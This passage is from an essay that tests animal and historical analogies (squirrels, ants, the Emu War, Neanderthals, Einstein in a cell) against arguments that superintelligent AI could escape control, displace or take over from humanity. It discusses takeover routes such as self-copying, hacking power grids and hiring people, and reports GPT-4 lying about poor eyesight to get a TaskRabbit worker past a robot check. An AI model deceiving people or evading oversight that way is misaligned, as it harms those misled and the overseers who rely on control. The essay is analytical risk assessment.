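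By these standards humans look more like wolves than rats. They breed slowly and need farmland, clean water and a fairly stable climate. They could also endanger an AI by switching it off or building a rival to it. Yampolskiy gave this on Triggernometry as a reason a superintelligence might want to get rid of people. An AI that did so for this reason would not be indifferent to them. Squirrels have never been able to build a competitor to humanity, so the squirrel analogy is too reassuring in this respect.

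On the other hand, humans displaced so many animals because they needed the same fertile land. An AI needs electricity, metals and cooling, and could in principle get them in places where few people live. Whether it would leave enough for humans depends largely on how much it wanted to do. People are no cleverer than they were in the 1850s, and probably fonder of wild animals, but wild mammals have declined since then because there are many more people and they keep far more livestock.

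People's concern for animals has still made a difference. The total weight of marine mammals has risen moderately in recent decades, after most countries gave up commercial whaling, and in the 1990s Americans brought wolves back to Yellowstone National Park. An AI with no concern for humans would have no reason to do anything similar for them. An AI that cared about people even a little might treat them much better than its own interests required.

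Huemer considers the objection that humans have often killed or enslaved other tribes, and still torture and eat other species, and he calls it "a fair point". He answers that people should model an AI on the best people they know, or perhaps make it love us. That may be good advice, but it abandons the argument from ants. Ants had no part in shaping human motives, so how humans treat them doesn't show whether developers would succeed in making an AI benevolent.

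### Would an AI trade with us?

Another hope is that a superintelligence would find it worthwhile to trade with humans. People often dismiss this by saying that we don't trade with ants, assuming this is because ants have nothing to offer. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks this explanation is wrong, because ants could clean the insides of pipes, keep other insects off crops or check walls for smoke. She roughly estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of food a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for $5, which would buy less than ten minutes of a human cleaner's time.

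Grace argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. People can't explain a job to an ant or promise to pay for it, and an ant may be unable to remember a deal for five minutes. If people could offer the ants in a kitchen a plate of honey in the garden for leaving at once, both sides would gain. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle doesn't apply to them. A superintelligence could offer people a simple deal even though it might have many ideas that no human could grasp.

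This difference is real, but it may not protect people for long. Grace points out that ants can do things humans can't, whereas AI may eventually be able to do everything people can. People might still find work then, because an AI could have better uses for its own time. But a buyer won't pay a worker more than the work is worth to them. If a machine can do a day's human work for one cent, a day's wage won't buy a day's food. Grace concludes only that we shouldn't expect to become useless to AI systems so easily, even if they take all the power.

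The analogy depends heavily on which insect is chosen. Beekeepers house honeybees and treat their diseases because they want honey and pollination. This is roughly mutualism, a lasting relation between two species that benefits both. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* argues that agents with conflicting goals usually end up in mutualism, conflict avoidance or indifference, none of which is a catastrophe. But the argument is about agents that are *both* powerful. Two strong countries can safely ignore each other because neither can freely build on the other's land. Squirrels lack this protection, while humans have it for as long as AI systems depend on power stations, chip factories and laws that people control.

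### The Emu War

The worried argument also assumes that humans get their way with animals when they try. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski, in the talk *Superintelligence* (2016), offers a counterexample from Australia. In the 1930s, Cegłowski says, the army set out to massacre emus (large flightless birds) to help struggling farmers, using machine guns mounted on fast trucks. The emus used guerrilla tactics and won a war "from which Australia has never recovered". Cegłowski tells this as a joke, but the serious point is that even groups of humans with all their technology can fail against much less intelligent creatures.

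The real campaign began in November 1932, when Major G. P. W. Meredith of the Royal Australian Artillery took only two soldiers, two machine guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition to a wheat-growing district of Western Australia, where some 20,000 emus were damaging the crops. The birds scattered when the shooting started. The soldiers tried mounting a gun on a truck, but it couldn't catch up with the emus and the ride was too rough for the gunner to fire. By the time the army withdrew in December, Meredith claimed 986 kills for 9,860 rounds. The ratio of exactly ten rounds per bird is suspicious, but even if the figure is right, the soldiers had killed only about one emu in twenty.

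Bounties and fences worked better. The government paid a bounty for dead emus, and hunters claimed about 57,000 in six months of 1934. Farmers also put up fences to keep the birds out. Emus are still common in Australia. The farmers wanted to save their wheat, so they had no need to get rid of every emu.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, answers the emu argument in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*: "Repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptive party." People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Scientists have also developed a way to give male mosquitoes a gene that makes them father only sons. The sons pass the gene on, until there are too few females to sustain the population.

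The emus fit this reply well, since it took Australians only about two years to find something that worked better than machine guns. Rats fit it less well, because people have been fighting them for thousands of years and most cities still have plenty. MIRI suggests that we could probably engineer a disease to kill all rats if we didn't mind the side effects, but nobody has done it.

MIRI's reply also assumes that the cleverer side can try again. Australia lost some ammunition and some wheat in 1932, and could then change its methods. An AI that tried and failed to seize power might not get a second chance, because people could shut it down and study what it had done. But they would have to notice the attempt and be willing to shut down a system that makes them money.

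Learning from failure also takes time. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that no amount of thinking can replace experiments, and that experiments on living cells can't go faster than the cells do. If an AI had to learn to defeat humans by trial and error, people would have some chance of catching it. But it might need fewer trials than the Australians did, because it could read about trials others had already run.

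The Emu War is a counterexample to the claim that the more intelligent side always wins, but we can learn much less from it about what usually happens. In the same period, hunters who just wanted meat and money wiped out the passenger pigeon, once one of the most numerous birds in North America.

### What a squirrel cannot foresee

The emus could run away from the guns, but Yampolskiy also claims that humans might not recognise a superintelligence's methods as a danger at all. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the host objects that there are only so many ways to kill everyone, such as nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, and that people could defend against them. Yampolskiy replies that squirrels planning to kill humans would have some methods in mind, but would never think of the ones people could come up with. He adds that defenders have to protect everything,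 while an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

Kelly rejects this argument's assumption that squirrels, humans and superintelligences stand on successively higher rungs of one ladder. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, because they are good at different things. Kelly says a squirrel can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. "For years" is probably an exaggeration, since squirrels bury acorns mainly to get through the next winter. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and that AIs will be better than people at some kinds of thinking and worse at others.

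Kelly is right that there are many kinds of intelligence, but a squirrel's memory for acorns doesn't help it when someone cuts down the oak. Good short-term memory hasn't given chimpanzees power over people either. An AI's weaknesses might limit its power over people as little as ours have limited our power over animals.

MIRI adds that some mental abilities are useful for a very wide range of tasks. Humans are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines, although our ancestors did none of these things and our brains have no separate part for each. Kelly expects a trade-off in which a mind that can do everything does nothing very well. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that the trade-offs limiting human thought need not limit artificial minds. For example, a brain has to run on what its owner can eat, while a data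 centre can use as much electricity as a city.

A weaker version of Kelly's view is more plausible. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, and to make errors that few humans would make. If so, people might be able to exploit an AI's weaknesses, at least until it or its developers fixed them. They might also see it fail at something easy and wrongly conclude that it couldn't do anything dangerous.

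The squirrel analogy also conflates failing to anticipate something with being unable to understand it. A general from 1800 would not have planned for an air raid but could have understood one after a short explanation, whereas no explanation would help a squirrel. Humans facing a superintelligence might often be in the general's position, which is better than the squirrel's but still bad if the explanation comes too late to act on.

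Unlike squirrels, people can also consider that something might outwit them. They can test a system before relying on it, keep it away from weapons, or decide not to build it. They can check some answers they could never have found themselves, as when a weak chess player follows a checkmate that a master has pointed out. Yampolskiy himself reasoned about a stronger mind on Triggernometry when he said that he can't predict a better chess player's moves but can predict that the player will win.

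That prediction works because everyone knows what a chess player is trying to do. If nobody knows what a superintelligence wants, we can infer from its skill that it will probably succeed, but not whether its success would be bad for people. The claim that we couldn't understand a superintelligence is therefore a reason to be uncertain about the outcome. To conclude that the outcome would be disastrous, Yampolskiy needs the other claim, that a superintelligence would harm us as a side effect of what it wanted, or some other argument about its goals.

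Hunt and Yampolskiy also argue that controlling a superintelligence would require people to explain and predict its choices and to verify those explanations and predictions, which they think is impossible. Control doesn't always require all of this. A bank can limit a brilliant trader's losses by capping the size of each trade, even if no one else there understands the trader's strategy. But the cap works only if the trader can't get round it, and people might not think of every way a superintelligence could get round its limits.

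## Neanderthals and the replacement of one species by another

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years, but died out within several thousand years of modern humans moving in. Some people who worry about AI see this as part of a pattern in which more capable species drive out less capable ones, and infer that more capable AI would drive out humans. Their argument is about species displacement, the decline or extinction of one species because another takes its resources, hunts it or changes its environment. Unlike the gorilla argument, which is about control, this one is about survival.

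In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment piece for New Scientist, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that humans used their cognitive abilities to outcompete other species for resources, and many of those species died out. AI systems could likewise take the resources that people need to survive. More concretely, AI could displace people economically, and also politically by manipulating them. Krueger thinks many people would run a system that was almost certain to bring them enormous wealth and power, even if there was a 1 per cent risk that it would get loose and wipe out humanity. The Neanderthal case differs in this respect, because as far as anyone knows, Neanderthals had no such incentive to bring modern humans into their territory.

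Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a much longer version of the argument, based on evolution. Natural selection occurs, with or without genes, when individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build new systems out of old ones and copy whatever sells. Hendrycks expects selection to favour "selfish" systems, meaning ones whose behaviour spreads them at the expense of others, whether or not they intend this. For example, an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so companies that use the first may do better.

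Hendrycks then compares AI and humans as competitors. Chips run at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI might have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second. It could also copy itself, whereas people need nine months to produce a child and about 20 years to bring it up. Hendrycks concludes that humans may end up "disempowered like animals before us".

AI systems could displace each other indefinitely without displacing any people, so Hendrycks has to show both that selection will make AI selfish and that selfish AI would win against humans. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute the first claim. Animal breeding also meets Hendrycks's conditions, but breeders can select for docility. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more that intelligent planners steer the process, the less it resembles natural selection in the wild, even in a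 ruthless market. But they agree that AI would be a grave danger if it ended up "going feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

### Extinctions without intelligence

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (Noema, July 2023), is the fullest attack on the claim that AI would displace humans. It argues that superior intelligence does not determine which species wipes out another. It cites the Late Devonian, roughly 370 million years ago, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped cause a mass extinction that killed three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

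The Devonian extinction shows that unintelligent species can cause extinctions, but Krueger's argument requires only that intelligence is one effective way to displace another species. The extinction also took a very long time and affected most kinds of sea life, so it is weak evidence about a contest between two species.

The brown tree snake is a better example for Richards and colleagues. It reached the Pacific island of Guam shortly after the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and within about 40 years it had wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. Birds are probably cleverer than snakes, but like the island animals killed by cats and rats, Guam's birds had no defence against a kind of predator they had never met. These cases suggest a version of the argument that doesn't rank species by intelligence, in which a newcomer is most dangerous when it can do something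 the residents have never had to cope with. A superintelligence would be such a newcomer, but so were many inventions that people have learned to live with.

Richards and colleagues say they know of no species except humans that has driven a less intelligent one extinct. Cats that wiped out island lizards may be a counterexample, although people brought the cats to the islands. If Richards and colleagues are right, the evidence that intelligence causes extinctions comes from a single species, no matter how many extinctions that species has caused.

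Richards and colleagues list three ways one species can kill off another. It can compete for the same resources, hunt or overconsume the other, or change the climate or surroundings until the other can't live there. They argue that none of these applies to AI "as it stands". People supply AI's energy, chips and networks, so it isn't competing with them for resources. It can't physically hunt anyone. Its effect on the climate is small, and people decide how many data centres to build.

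This list is more useful than a ranking by intelligence. But Krueger and Hendrycks are worried about later systems, so it matters what would have to change for each item to apply. Ecologists have a fairly exact answer for competition.

### How one species excludes another

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks hadn't used a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. The standard model of competition between species dates from the 1920s and 1930s, when Alfred Lotka, Vito Volterra and Georgy Gause developed it. For two species that live off the same resources, it consists of two equations:

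dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − a₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − a₂₁N₁) / K₂

- N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of individuals in species 1 and species 2, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which those numbers change over time.
- r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates per head when each species has plenty of everything.
- K₁ and K₂ are the numbers that the environment could support if the other species were absent.
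- a₁₂ is how much one member of species 2 takes away from species 1, compared with what another member of species 1 would take. At 1 the effect is the same, and at 0 there is no competition. a₂₁ is the effect of one member of species 1 on species 2.

Species 1 drives out species 2, whatever their starting numbers, if K₁ > a₁₂K₂ and K₂ < a₂₁K₁. The first inequality means that a few members of species 1 can multiply even where species 2 has filled the land. The second means that a few members of species 2 can't multiply where species 1 has filled it.

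Suppose a valley could support 800 residents (species 2) or 1,000 newcomers (species 1). Both populations can grow by 2 per cent a year, and they live in exactly the same way, so a₁₂ and a₂₁ are both 1. Ten newcomers arrive when the valley is full of residents. Their growth rate is 0.02 × (1,000 − 10 − 800)/1,000, or about 0.4 per cent a year. The residents' growth rate is 0.02 × (800 − 800 − 10)/800, which is just below zero. After about 1,100 years there are roughly 440 of each. After about 2,500 years a single resident is left. If the valley could support 900 residents instead of 800, they would still die out, but it would take about 5,400 years.

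Nobody in this valley fights, and the newcomers' advantage is modest. The general result, which ecologists call competitive exclusion, is that two species can't coexist permanently if they depend on the same limited resources in exactly the same way.

The result depends heavily on how strongly the two species compete. If a₁₂ and a₂₁ are both 0.5, because the newcomers mostly eat different food, the valley ends up with 800 newcomers and 400 residents. If both are 1.5, because each species harms the other more than it harms itself, the ten newcomers die out, even though the valley could support more of them than of the residents. The species that fills the valley first then keeps it. People might hope to be in the residents' position with AI, because they already own the land and the power stations.

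The equations contain no term for intelligence. A cleverer species gains from its intelligence only if it can feed more of its members from the same land, take more from its competitor, or protect its own share. David Klotz (2026) notes in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that the human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest, so a large-brained species needs more food per head, which is a disadvantage unless its brain helps it find more. The growth rates don't appear in the condition for exclusion either. They mostly affect how long the replacement takes, so Hendrycks's point about how fast AI can copy itself suggests that any displacement would be quick, but is much weaker evidence that displacement will happen.

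*Resource competition and technological diversity* presents a version of the equations based on how much food each species consumes. Each population grows until the two together leave too little food for it to keep growing, so the species that can survive on less food starves the other out. Researchers have used this version to model new technologies replacing old ones, so applying the equations to AI isn't far-fetched.

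Applying the displacement argument to AI raises two problems. First, it isn't clear what counts as one AI, since a single model can run as thousands of copies. Second, AI for now depends on people to operate the power stations, and a population that would die along with its competitor can't permanently exclude it. The argument is therefore a forecast that AI will stop needing people while still using things that people need.

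### What happened to the Neanderthals

The ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated more than half a million years ago. Neanderthals eventually lived from Iberia to the Altai mountains in Siberia, and they died out about 40,000 years ago, after coexisting with modern humans for several thousand years. The two groups had children together. According to *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, people outside sub-Saharan Africa today get about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals on average, and individuals range from 1 to 4 per cent.

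Neanderthals were probably few in number shortly before they disappeared. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, estimate that there were only a few thousand of them and 10 to 100 times as many modern humans. But the estimates they cite for modern humans in Eurasia range from 5,000 to more than a million, so these ratios are very uncertain.

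Researchers have four main explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance, and more than one may be true: competition, climate, the dangers of being a small population, and interbreeding. The displacement argument depends on competition. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations to work out where each group could live. They found that Neanderthals and modern humans used similar niches, and concluded that competition with modern humans caused the Neanderthals' extinction. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe*, a 2023 study, found that coexistence depended partly on how many plant-eating animals the land could support, and that the replacement was neither simple nor fast. Both findings are what we would expect from competitive exclusion.

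Climate alone is a weaker explanation. According to *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, the area suitable for Neanderthals stayed stable or grew while their numbers fell. The study suggests that some groups became stuck in regions that were getting worse, such as Iberia, and lost contact with the others. It also notes that nobody has substantiated direct fighting between Neanderthals and modern humans. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) simulated both populations in Iberia. The results suggest that the Neanderthals were already declining, mostly in coastal refuges, when modern humans arrived, and that a severe cold period had probably sped up the decline.

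The Neanderthals may have died out because there were too few of them. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) modelled inbreeding, the difficulty of finding mates in a small population, and random fluctuations in births and deaths. They found that these might have been enough to wipe out the Neanderthals without any competition, even if Neanderthals were mentally identical to modern humans.

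New DNA evidence makes inbreeding a less likely cause of the Neanderthals' extinction, at least in one region. The geneticist Benjamin Peter, quoted in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026), says a population in Belgium and France "does not seem to be dying out". His team studied 27 Neanderthals who lived there between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago and found almost no mating between relatives as close as first cousins. The team's paper, *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, reports no significant rise in harmful mutations between early and late Neanderthals. Groups elsewhere may have been less healthy, and a population can die out from bad luck without inbreeding.

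Neanderthals had also recovered from an earlier decline. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, published in March 2026, traces most late European Neanderthals to a population that began to spread from south-western France about 65,000 years ago, after the Neanderthals' range had shrunk. Neanderthals declined again while modern humans were moving into Europe, and didn't recover. This fits the competition theory, though a worse climate or worse luck could also explain the difference.

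Amadei and colleagues offer an explanation in which neither side has any advantage. In their model, small groups of modern humans keep joining Neanderthal communities and having children there, and over 10,000 to 30,000 years the newcomers' genes replace almost all the Neanderthal ones. This result depends mostly on the assumption that the supply of modern humans is practically unlimited. The model doesn't explain why there were so many more modern humans. Their abilities mattered if they were more numerous because they had better tools or cooperated better, but intelligence may have had little to do with it if they just came from a larger and warmer continent.

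The most recent modelling also suggests that the size of the modern human population mattered a great deal. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction*, a newsletter article from November 2026, describes a study that simulated Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago. In these simulations, climate rarely drove the Neanderthals to extinction unless the incoming population of modern humans grew large.

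On this evidence, it is safer to say that the more numerous species won than that the smarter one did. We can't test Neanderthals' intelligence, and their brains were about as big as ours. Sahlins and Osborne (2026) point out in *News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties* that theories about Neanderthal extinction often reflect the fears of the people who hold them. Someone worried about superintelligence will naturally notice the theories in which the smarter species wins, and a sceptic will prefer Vaesen's.

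The Neanderthals are still relevant to AI if numbers decided their fate, because developers can run as many copies of a system as they have chips for. Their case also shows how hard gradual displacement could be for any one generation to notice. In the valley example, the residents lose less than 2 per cent of their population per generation over the first thousand years.

One large difference is that humans and Neanderthals interbred, whereas people can't have children with software. Neanderthal DNA makes up two per cent of the DNA of nearly seven billion people. That adds up to more than 100 million complete genomes, so there is far more Neanderthal DNA in the world now than when Neanderthals were alive. The nearest equivalent would be human ideas surviving in systems that had learned from human writing, but their survival wouldn't help any humans.

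### Resources, weapons and climate in 2026

AI uses more resources than it did when Richards and colleagues wrote their article. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's April 2026 report *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that this would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 and that AI facilities would account for about three-quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The world uses very roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so all data centres account for less than 2 per cent now and would account for about 3 per cent in 2030.

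These shares are small, but if data centres kept doubling their electricity use every five years, by about 2055 they would need as much as the whole world uses today. Shortages or better chips could slow the growth, so this is not a forecast, but it shows that a small share today does not guarantee a small share in the next generation.

For now, people are competing with each other for resources. When a new data centre raises a family's electricity bill, the family loses out to the company that owns the data centre and the customers who use it. Krueger's economic version of the argument could start this way, with people bidding for resources on behalf of AI systems long before any system wanted them for itself.

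AI also depends heavily on human labour. The International Energy Agency says that grid connection delays and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are holding back the growth of data centres. People do most of the work of fixing these problems. Richards and colleagues argue that AI could do without people only if machines took over mining, shipping, building power stations and making chips, along with everything that links these industries. They expect robotics to progress much more slowly than AI, because each robot has to be built, whereas copying software is almost instant.

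Robotics has progressed, but it hasn't come close to this. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, roughly twice as many as ten years earlier. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but people still clean and repair them. So Richards and colleagues have been right about this so far. But they may overstate how separate robotics and AI are, because a robot's usefulness depends largely on its software, and better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

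The conclusion that a superintelligence would protect humanity because it depends on human labour is much less convincing. On this argument, it would recognise that people are as essential to it as oxygen-producing plants are to us. But people have cleared about a third of the world's forests while depending on plants for oxygen. Needing plants in general doesn't protect any particular forest, and an AI that needed electricians and miners similarly wouldn't necessarily need eight billion people. Being needed also doesn't give people control. Medieval lords depended on peasants for all their food, but the peasants still had to obey them. AI's dependence on labour is therefore a good reason to doubt that it will soon cause human extinction, but it gives little reason to doubt that people could lose control.

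AI hunting humans is slightly more plausible than it was in 2023, because some military drones can now steer themselves onto a target after a pilot has chosen it. But people still build and launch these drones, and they couldn't threaten humanity's survival. Richards and colleagues accept that an AI with control over weapons of mass destruction could kill huge numbers of people. They think everyone should try to stop governments from building such weapons, whether or not superintelligence is coming.

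The Devonian plants harmed their victims by changing the environment. Of the ways an AI could threaten humans, this one least requires it to want anything. At current scales, AI's effect on the environment doesn't threaten human survival. Richards and colleagues point out that construction and transport together produce more than a third of carbon emissions, far more than AI does. To make the planet unliveable, AI would need an industrial base many times larger than today's, and for now people would have to build it.

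### Would people stop it in time?

Richards and colleagues think that fully automating the economy would take a long time, which would give people many chances to step in. In their reply, Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and distinguish chances before a superintelligence exists from chances afterwards.

They think later chances to stop a superintelligence would be nearly useless. It could make money on financial markets, win people over, and use unknown software flaws to break into power grids or military networks. It wouldn't need anyone to give it access to weapons. By the time people tried to switch it off, it might have copied itself elsewhere, or essential services might depend on it.

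Much of this follows from defining a superintelligence as far better than humans at almost everything, including persuasion. Even so, most of the methods on the list would get people to work for the AI rather than let it do without them. Money is useful only if someone will sell something, and a hacked power station still needs fuel and repairs. Swoboda and colleagues give good reasons to think AI could take control while it still depended on human labour. They don't show that it could survive without people, which is what Richards and colleagues mainly deny.

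Their case against relying on the earlier chances is stronger. To stop a dangerous superintelligence before it exists, people would have to recognise that they were about to build one and then agree not to. But AI models have developed abilities that their makers didn't predict, and the tools for studying how models work can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Agreement is also hard to reach. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, no leading lab paused.

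That refusal is only modest evidence of how the labs would act in a real emergency. They may have thought the danger was still remote, and clear signs of danger might change their minds. But a more powerful system would probably also be more profitable, and only one person or group has to take Krueger's gamble, with its 1 per cent risk of killing everyone. Checkpoints are also less useful when change is gradual, because people can reasonably decide at each one that the next small step is safe.

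### Does intelligence help a species last?

Krueger and Hendrycks both treat human intelligence as a great evolutionary success. Klotz argued in August 2026 that it is far too early to say so. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion, both without anything like general intelligence.

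Mass extinctions don't seem to have favoured clever animals either. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76 per cent of species died out. Small bodies, varied diets and living in burrows or water helped animals survive, but researchers haven't identified brain size as a factor. Klotz also cites evidence that mammals with larger brains are now at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Among birds, by contrast, individuals of larger-brained species are less likely to die in a given period. Intelligence could therefore help an individual survive while making its species more likely to go extinct.

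Klotz claims that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that endangers the species using it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming and another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz thinks any general intelligence's power to change its surroundings will tend to grow faster than its ability to predict the results. An AI would have the same weakness even if it did exactly what people wanted.

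The comparison with horseshoe crabs is somewhat unfair, because modern humans are a single species and horseshoe crabs are a whole group. The horseshoe crabs alive today are not the same species as those of 450 million years ago, so mammals would be a better match than modern humans. Species without much intelligence may also endanger themselves. Some geologists think that oxygen released by cyanobacteria set off an ice age that covered most of the planet, which would have been very bad for the cyanobacteria, since they need sunlight.

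Klotz thinks the strongest objection is that intelligence might prevent extinction, but calls it speculative. It is slightly less speculative than Klotz suggests, because in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Klotz's better answer is that humans seem to create new dangers faster than they learn to deal with them.

Even if Klotz is right, the displacement argument still holds, because a species doesn't have to last long to wipe out others. Modern humans have helped to cause many extinctions within their 300,000 years, and Neanderthals, by Amadei and colleagues' dates, had been around for longer than that when they disappeared. Klotz's argument does add a possibility that Krueger and Hendrycks leave out, that AI might displace people and then die out too, for instance by wrecking the power stations and factories that both depend on.

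## Einstein and the malevolent genius

The cleverest people have rarely been the most powerful or the most dangerous. Albert Einstein never ran a country or commanded an army. Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who are not usually counted among the great minds of their century, caused tens of millions of deaths between them through parties, police forces and soldiers. Some sceptics conclude that a machine as clever as Einstein would not necessarily threaten humanity, even if it wanted to kill everyone. Their comparison shows the effect of intelligence alone more clearly than comparisons with gorillas or Neanderthals do, because people differ from each other much less than species do.

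Intelligence often contributes very little to a person's power. In 1940 the US Army refused Einstein clearance to work on the atomic research that his letter to President Roosevelt had helped to start. Alan Turing strengthened the British state by helping it to read German codes during the Second World War, but this gave him no power over the state, and in 1952 a British court convicted him of gross indecency for a relationship with a man.

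*How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* uses Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician who mailed bombs to people he had mostly never met, as its example of a malevolent genius. Huemer gives Kaczynski's IQ as 167 and says that he was much smarter than any of his guards but was not going to escape. He never did, and he died in custody in 2023.

Kaczynski's years of freedom support the objection even better than his years in prison. He started sending bombs in 1978, and the FBI didn't identify him until shortly before his arrest in 1996. He was intelligent and wanted to kill, and in that time he killed three people and injured 23. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, a great deal of money and its own chemical plant. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people but came nowhere near threatening the human species.

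### Two cats, a cell and a desert island

Huemer thinks the same would be true of any genius. Einstein would beat a prison guard in a contest of wits from equal positions, but if Einstein starts inside the cell and the guard outside, "the genius is never getting out". Huemer expects people to give themselves such starting advantages over any AI they build. He thinks some advantages are too big for even perfect play to overcome, and illustrates this with a chess handicap.

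Cegłowski gives the example of Stephen Hawking and his cat. Hawking was far more intelligent than the cat, but he couldn't have talked an unwilling cat into its carrier, even if he had spent his career on feline psychology instead of physics. Cegłowski expects people to object that the example is unfair because Hawking could hardly move. He answers that an AI on a server would have no body either, and would have to get what it wanted by talking to people. For an AI with a body, he gives the example of Einstein and his cat. Einstein was burly, according to Cegłowski, but he would have had to force the cat into the carrier, and it could have put up a good fight.

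Cegłowski also argues that a lone genius achieves little. The castaways in the 1960s television comedy *Gilligan's Island* include a brilliant professor who makes a radio out of coconuts, but they never build a boat. If Intel's best chip designers were on a desert island, Cegłowski says, it would be centuries before they could make chips again. This is the same argument as the cultural explanation of human power, with chip designers in place of Alice, the stone-age genius.

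Some of these examples are weak evidence. Owners get cats into carriers every day by leaving the carrier open for a week with food in it, or by wrapping the cat in a towel. MIRI points out that force isn't necessary if there is time to train the cat with rewards. The castaways stayed on their island mainly because the series would have ended if they had left. But the chip designers are a serious example, because even a whole team of very clever people with the right knowledge would be helpless without factories and suppliers.

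### What the objection shows and what it assumes

These cases refute anyone who goes straight from "it is smarter" to "it wins". A mind needs some way to act on the world and something to act with, and a strong enough lock will hold a physicist as well as it holds a burglar. However, a machine could match Einstein's intellect and still be unlike him in ways that affect the outcome:

- There was only one Einstein, but developers can run many copies of a system.
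- Einstein thought at human speed.
- He had a body, which a cell could hold and which could be in only one place.
- In Huemer's example, somebody has locked the door before the contest starts.
- Einstein was no cleverer than a human can be, and a superintelligence would be.

Huemer's example depends on the genius having a body that can be locked up, while the example of Hawking's cat depends on the genius having hardly any use of his body. Software would be as unable as Hawking to grab anything, but unlike a prisoner, it could be copied, and the copy could leave while the original stayed where it was.

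The objection also assumes that brilliant people have tried to gain power and failed, but most haven't tried. In 1952 the Israeli government offered Einstein the presidency, a largely ceremonial post, and he turned it down. Cegłowski says that the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who did nothing but smoke cannabis and play *World of Warcraft*. He tells this story to suggest that an AI might be idle too, but it weakens the argument from history. If most brilliant people don't want power, their lack of it is weak evidence of what a brilliant mind that wanted power could do.

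People who are both brilliant and murderous must be very rare, which is why Kaczynski is the usual example. Suppose one person in a million is as clever as Einstein, and one in ten thousand would kill everybody if they could. If the two traits are unrelated, the world's eight billion people include about 8,000 who are that clever, and on average fewer than one of those would kill everybody. These figures are invented, but if the real ones are at all similar, the objection relies on an experiment that has hardly ever happened.

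In reply to the point about idleness, MIRI argues that laziness is harder to specify than maximisation, and that there is more money in systems that solve many problems quickly than in one that only plays a game. The argument about specification is less relevant now that developers start by training models on human writing instead of writing out a goal for them. The commercial argument still holds, because nobody would pay for a system as idle as Cegłowski's roommate.

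### Hands for hire

Hawking would have got the cat into a carrier by asking one of his assistants to do it. For decades he wrote books, gave lectures and ran a household by selecting words on a screen. MIRI argues that an AI with an internet connection could likewise trade shares, open an email account, make phone calls, rent computers and hire people. If it needed a cat in a carrier, it could pay somebody on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs. MIRI adds that humans are easier to influence with words than cats are, because humans act on promises, threats and reasoning.

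Something like this happened in 2023, when outside testers gave GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, a task that required getting past a website's check for robots. The model asked a TaskRabbit worker to do the check. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker helped. The model didn't escape, since the testers had set up the situation and carried out steps it couldn't manage, but one person did a small job for a machine without knowing it.

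Getting people to do a small job is much easier than getting them to carry out a coup. Hawking's assistants worked for him because he was a famous professor with a salary and legal rights, and they would have refused to help him hurt anyone. An AI would have to pay, deceive or persuade people, and those working on a large project would have many chances to become suspicious. Cegłowski also doubts that a much more intelligent system would understand humans well enough, since we understand cats so badly. This argument seems weaker, because AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, while cats can't tell us about themselves in writing.

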